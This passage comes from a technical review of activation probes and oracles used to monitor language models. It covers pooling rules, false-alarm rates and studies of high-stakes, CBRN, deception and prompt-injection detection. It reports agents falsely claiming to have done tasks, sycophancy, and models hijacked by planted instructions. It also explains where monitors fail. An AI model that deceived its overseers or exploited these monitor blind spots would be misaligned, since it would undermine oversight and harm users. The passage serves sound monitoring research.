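| Attention, lead of 5 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 |

The maximum keeps the evidence at full strength, but it does the same for every mistake. If each token of a harmless text falsely exceeds the threshold with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the rule flags

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

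of harmless 1,000-token texts. To keep that figure at 1%, the error rate per token would have to be about one in 100,000, and for a million tokens about one in 100 million. Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If false alarms came in runs of ten tokens, the same error rate per token would flag only about 10% of the texts.

A compromise is to average token scores over short windows and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, a single 8 among zeros counts as 0.8, but a ten-token phrase that scores 8 throughout still counts as 8.

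The names of these rules can be ambiguous about whether pooling happens before or after the probe is applied. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) pools the activations first, then applies the linear probe. The order makes no difference for the mean. For the maximum, pooling first takes the largest value in each coordinate separately, so the pooled vector can combine values from many tokens and resemble none of their activations.

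### Where the evidence is

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets, most of them real conversations or records. Attention, the mean and a softmax weighting based on the probe's own scores worked best, and the last token consistently did badly. This is probably because the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation. On one medical dataset, the maximum and the windowed maximum did almost as well as the best rules, perhaps because a few specific words were enough to show the stakes.

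Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, ran the same comparison on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, for three behaviours. For high stakes, logistic probes on real conversations had an AUROC of 0.774 with mean pooling and 0.755 with attention pooling, while last-token probes reached about 0.69. For sycophancy, last-token probes did best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on a test set about arithmetic, and mean probes did worst. The sycophantic and honest replies in this data share a template and differ mainly in the final word or number, so averaging dilutes the difference. Attention pooling stayed competitive because it could give more weight to the informative tokens. In one example, it put 0.38 of its weight on the token that repeated the user's answer.

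The probes may also be using that repetition as a shortcut. An honest model repeats the user's answer too when the user is right, and Bajwa and Poesio didn't test whether their probes can separate honest agreement from sycophancy. Changing the data affected performance more than changing the pooling rule. All the high-stakes probes lost 0.20 to 0.28 AUROC when moved from synthetic prompts to real conversations, while the best and worst pooling rules differed by about 0.09.

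Developers can't always switch rules after training either. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token did worse in every case when researchers applied it to all tokens and kept the highest score. Activations at other tokens have a different mean and spread, so a score that indicates harmful content at the last token may mean little at the others. A probe trained on all tokens might have done better, but the paper didn't test one.

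Learned weights don't always help. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling did worse than a plain mean. This was partly because one class was much more common in the training data, but balancing the classes narrowed the gap without closing it.

### Gemini and the million-token prompt

Long prompts turn this into a practical problem. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, since training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and set the thresholds on short prompts too. For the test, they hid harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These are some of the results:

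| Detector | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum, trained with attention | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, trained with the maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
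| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean fails for the reason in the worked example. A 100-token request that scores 8 throughout raises the mean of a 900,000-token prompt by less than 0.001. A lower threshold wouldn't help much, because scores on ordinary code surely vary by more than that. In Kramár and colleagues' results on long contexts, attention pooling raised no false alarms and missed most attacks, which contradicts their statement that it triggers too often.

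The moving average in the fourth row smooths only weakly because it gives half its weight to the current token. A lone value of 8 still contributes 4, which may explain many of the average's false alarms. The selected probe uses ten-token windows and does nearly as well on long prompts as the probe trained on them.

How a probe is trained matters as much as the final rule. Under the same maximum rule, a probe trained for attention pooling flagged 44.0% of harmless long prompts, one trained for the maximum flagged 7.8%, and one trained for windows flagged 1.9%.

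Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds, because almost all traffic is harmless. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. The cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and made fewer errors, although the error bars overlap.

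### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

Anthropic arrived at a similar design. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model while adding almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then built a full system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, around a probe that detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

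The probe scores a reply while the model is still writing it, so it can't pool information from the whole reply. But its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on harmless text.

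Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the scores over the last $M = 16$ tokens, so that one stray token can't trigger an alarm, and they weighted the loss at each position by how harmful the text looks to the probe at that point:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} s_{t-k}, \qquad L = \sum_t \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}\; \ell\!\left(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\right)$$

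Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, $\ell$ is cross-entropy and $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 1. Positions with a low score get almost no weight, so the probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm gets most of the weight, which suits a system where one alarm stops the reply. Each change helped on its own, and both together worked best. The probe also did better with activations from all layers than with any smaller selection tested.

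In the final system, a high probe score only sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the decision combines the two scores. In a one-month trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A high probe score alone is therefore weak evidence of harm. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more compute.

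The probe and a separate classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe captures complementary signals. Those signals could still be in the text. The probe in that test used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either classifier, and may simply benefit from that model's better understanding of the same text.

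### Why a high AUROC can mislead

A monitor that interrupts users needs a very low false-alarm rate, and AUROC gives little weight to performance at such rates. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, and false-alarm rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of that curve's width. A detector could catch nothing at false-alarm rates below 1% and everything at higher rates, and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

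In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated applications and put them under pressure, for instance by limiting searches or showing a notice from a supposed authority. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the requested emails. A language model compared each report with the log of what had happened, and its verdicts served as labels for probes. A transcript's score was the highest probe score on any of the agent's tokens.

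The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on Gemini transcripts. Its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold:

| False-alarm rate | Transcripts with false claims detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

With only 37 positive cases, the true detection rate behind the 18.9% could be anywhere from about 9% to 34%. The two columns also use different units, since *AgentDecept* counts false alarms per neutral turn and detections per transcript. Transcripts average 16 turns, so independent errors at 1% per turn would flag 15% of honest transcripts. But if the AUROC of 0.979 was computed over whole transcripts, the share of honest transcripts flagged, $f$, is at most 2.6%. This is because 81% of the deceptive transcripts score below the alarm threshold, so every falsely flagged transcript outranks all of them, and $0.81f$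 can't exceed $1 - 0.979$. The false alarms would then probably cluster in a few transcripts.

AUROC also doesn't reflect how common deception is, even though that affects how useful an alarm is. The benchmark judged GPT-6 Astra deceptive in 1.7% of cases. Among 1,000 transcripts with 20 deceptive ones, a detector that catches 18.9% at a false-alarm rate of 1% per transcript would find about 4 and falsely flag about 10. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would find all 20 and falsely flag 49. McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar drop. Their attention probe averaged more than 0.95 AUROC on development data, but their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried. They recommend using such probes as a first filter.

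*AgentDecept* ran Gemini's finished transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations, with no access to Gemini's own. The probe's success shows that GLM-4.7-Flash represents something about the text that correlates with false claims. It isn't evidence that Gemini internally represented its own report as false.

### In the context, registered, acted on

An alarm could mean that some information was in the context, that the model registered it, or that it changed what the model did. "Registered" here means that activations at a later position distinguish contexts with the information from those without it. Injected instructions are a good test because researchers know exactly when one was present and can check whether the model followed it.

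Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied agents that use tools to read emails, web pages and other outside text. Some of that text contained instructions planted by an attacker. The researchers labelled a turn positive if the latest tool result contained such an instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. They placed a linear probe at the token that marks the start of the model's turn, before the model had written anything.

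In eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes had AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979 on types of attack, tasks and agent instructions that were all absent from the probes' training data. These figures are slightly optimistic because Dong and colleagues report the layer that did best on this test for each model. As with harmfulness at the template tokens, attention must have carried the signal to where the probes read it.

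A model may still obey injections even when the probe detects them well. The probe worked well in Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2, which rarely obey, and in Qwen3-8B, where 47.2% of attacks succeeded in the hardest settings. Dong and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning at 634 turns where the probe had detected an injection. In one common failure, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. In another, it mentioned the risk, but the model took the unsafe action anyway.

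It is less clear what the models register. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best probe was at layer 2 of 32, where little processing has happened, so it may depend on fairly superficial features of the planted text. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to choose between 128 pairs of opposing statements and checked which choices tracked the probe's score. The statement that a prompt injection was present was never the best match. In Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, a narrower idea than an attack.

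A monitor can still benefit from a signal that the model fails to act on. Dong and colleagues added a short warning to the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe fired, and kept it there for the next three turns. They compared this with giving the warning on every turn. Each cell shows the share of attacks that succeeded, then the score on ordinary tasks without an attack:

| Model | No warning | Warning on every turn | Warning when the probe fires |
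|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |

The warning itself provides nearly all the protection. The probe limits the warning to the turns that need it, so ordinary work suffers less. This works even if the model does not use the probe's direction.

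The same alarm is weak evidence about the model's behavior, though. In the three most resistant models, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, so even with a perfect detector of injected text, only about one alarm in sixty would correspond to an actual hijacking. Similarly, the probes for planted arithmetic errors detected the errors but couldn't predict wrong answers.

Looking at what the agent did may be a better way to learn whether an attack worked. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small network on logs of tool calls, with no access to activations. The network labels each step as benign, the entry point of an attack, hijacked, or a resisted attack. On the test set, it raised no alarm for any of 218 resisted attacks and found the exact entry point in 98.7% of successful ones. The logs are synthetic and come from a single generator, so these figures may not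 hold elsewhere. A log also records an action only after the agent has taken it, whereas a probe can raise an alarm beforehand.

### Predicting a wrong action

Researchers can also train a probe directly on what an agent does. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) labelled each step by whether the agent's tool calls matched the correct ones. They trained probes at the last token of the prompt, using only ordinary runs, then tested them on ordinary runs and under three kinds of attack. They compared the probes with a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, the average entropy of its output probabilities while it wrote the call.

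In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.695 on ordinary runs and 0.702 under prompt injection. Under a condition called system override, it fell to 0.431, slightly worse than chance, while entropy scored 0.758. Entropy also scored higher than the probe in every other combination of model and condition, but only the differences in Qwen2.5-14B under system override were significant after correction for multiple tests.

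The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe has to predict the error before the model writes the call, while entropy is available only afterward. The probes were also weak to begin with, since they had about 1,000 training steps across three models and used activations from the last layer only. Bhandari and Lingthep don't determine the cause of the drop. Under attack, the probe may be detecting the unusual situation, which needn't have much to do with whether the next call is correct. They warn against treating a detector of exposure as a detector of wrong actions. The label ambiguity in the ally-and-rival game is a related danger.

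### Readers that answer in words

A probe gives a number for one property that its developers chose in advance, while some newer tools turn activations into sentences. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a natural-language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

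Gemma-3-27B was asked to summarise the main findings in 50 hospital discharge letters, each with a planted instruction to write a short, optimistic paragraph without diagnoses. The instruction was disguised as a style guide. Hauke and colleagues described the activation at every token of the model's answer and gave the descriptions to a judge, another language model that saw neither the letter nor the instruction. The judge detected the manipulation in 49 of 50 cases from the descriptions and in 2 of 50 from the answers themselves. On letters without the planted instruction, it raised one false alarm from the descriptions and none from the answers.

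These descriptions come from the answer's own tokens and mention things like positive, reassuring language throughout, so they are closer to evidence about conduct than a probe at the planted text would be. But the contrast between 49 and 2 depends on what the judge could see. An omission is hard to notice without the original letter to compare with the answer. Hauke and colleagues withheld the letter because the planted instruction could have manipulated the judge too.

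Even in this small study, the method missed most cases of one attack. This was in another task, where the planted text told the model to recommend particular drugs while appearing neutral. One version changed the model's behavior more reliably than any other attack and was also the hardest to detect. The model recommended the targeted blood-pressure drug in all 50 answers, but the judge detected only 7 cases from the descriptions and none from the answers.

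Hauke and colleagues then tried 20 harmful medical requests and described the activations while the model was still processing each request. The descriptions mentioned safety concerns for 11 of the 14 requests the model later refused, all 6 it complied with, and none of 20 harmless ones. These concerns distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but did not predict whether the model would refuse, which fits the finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different positions.

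Activation oracles are more flexible. They are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as which secret word it is hiding. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested them on versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to hint at a word such as "leaf" or "moon" without saying it. They expected that an oracle trained on the activations of one such model would become an expert on it. For the models trained only on this game, they found the opposite:

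| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word recovered | Word or a close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Linear probes could still decode the word inside the failing oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but not its answer. An oracle can therefore fail in the same way as the models it is meant to monitor. A plausible reason is that the hidden word was present in all of the oracle's training activations, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. This is a problem for auditors because an oracle trained on the suspect model can be worst at reporting information that is always present in that model's activations.
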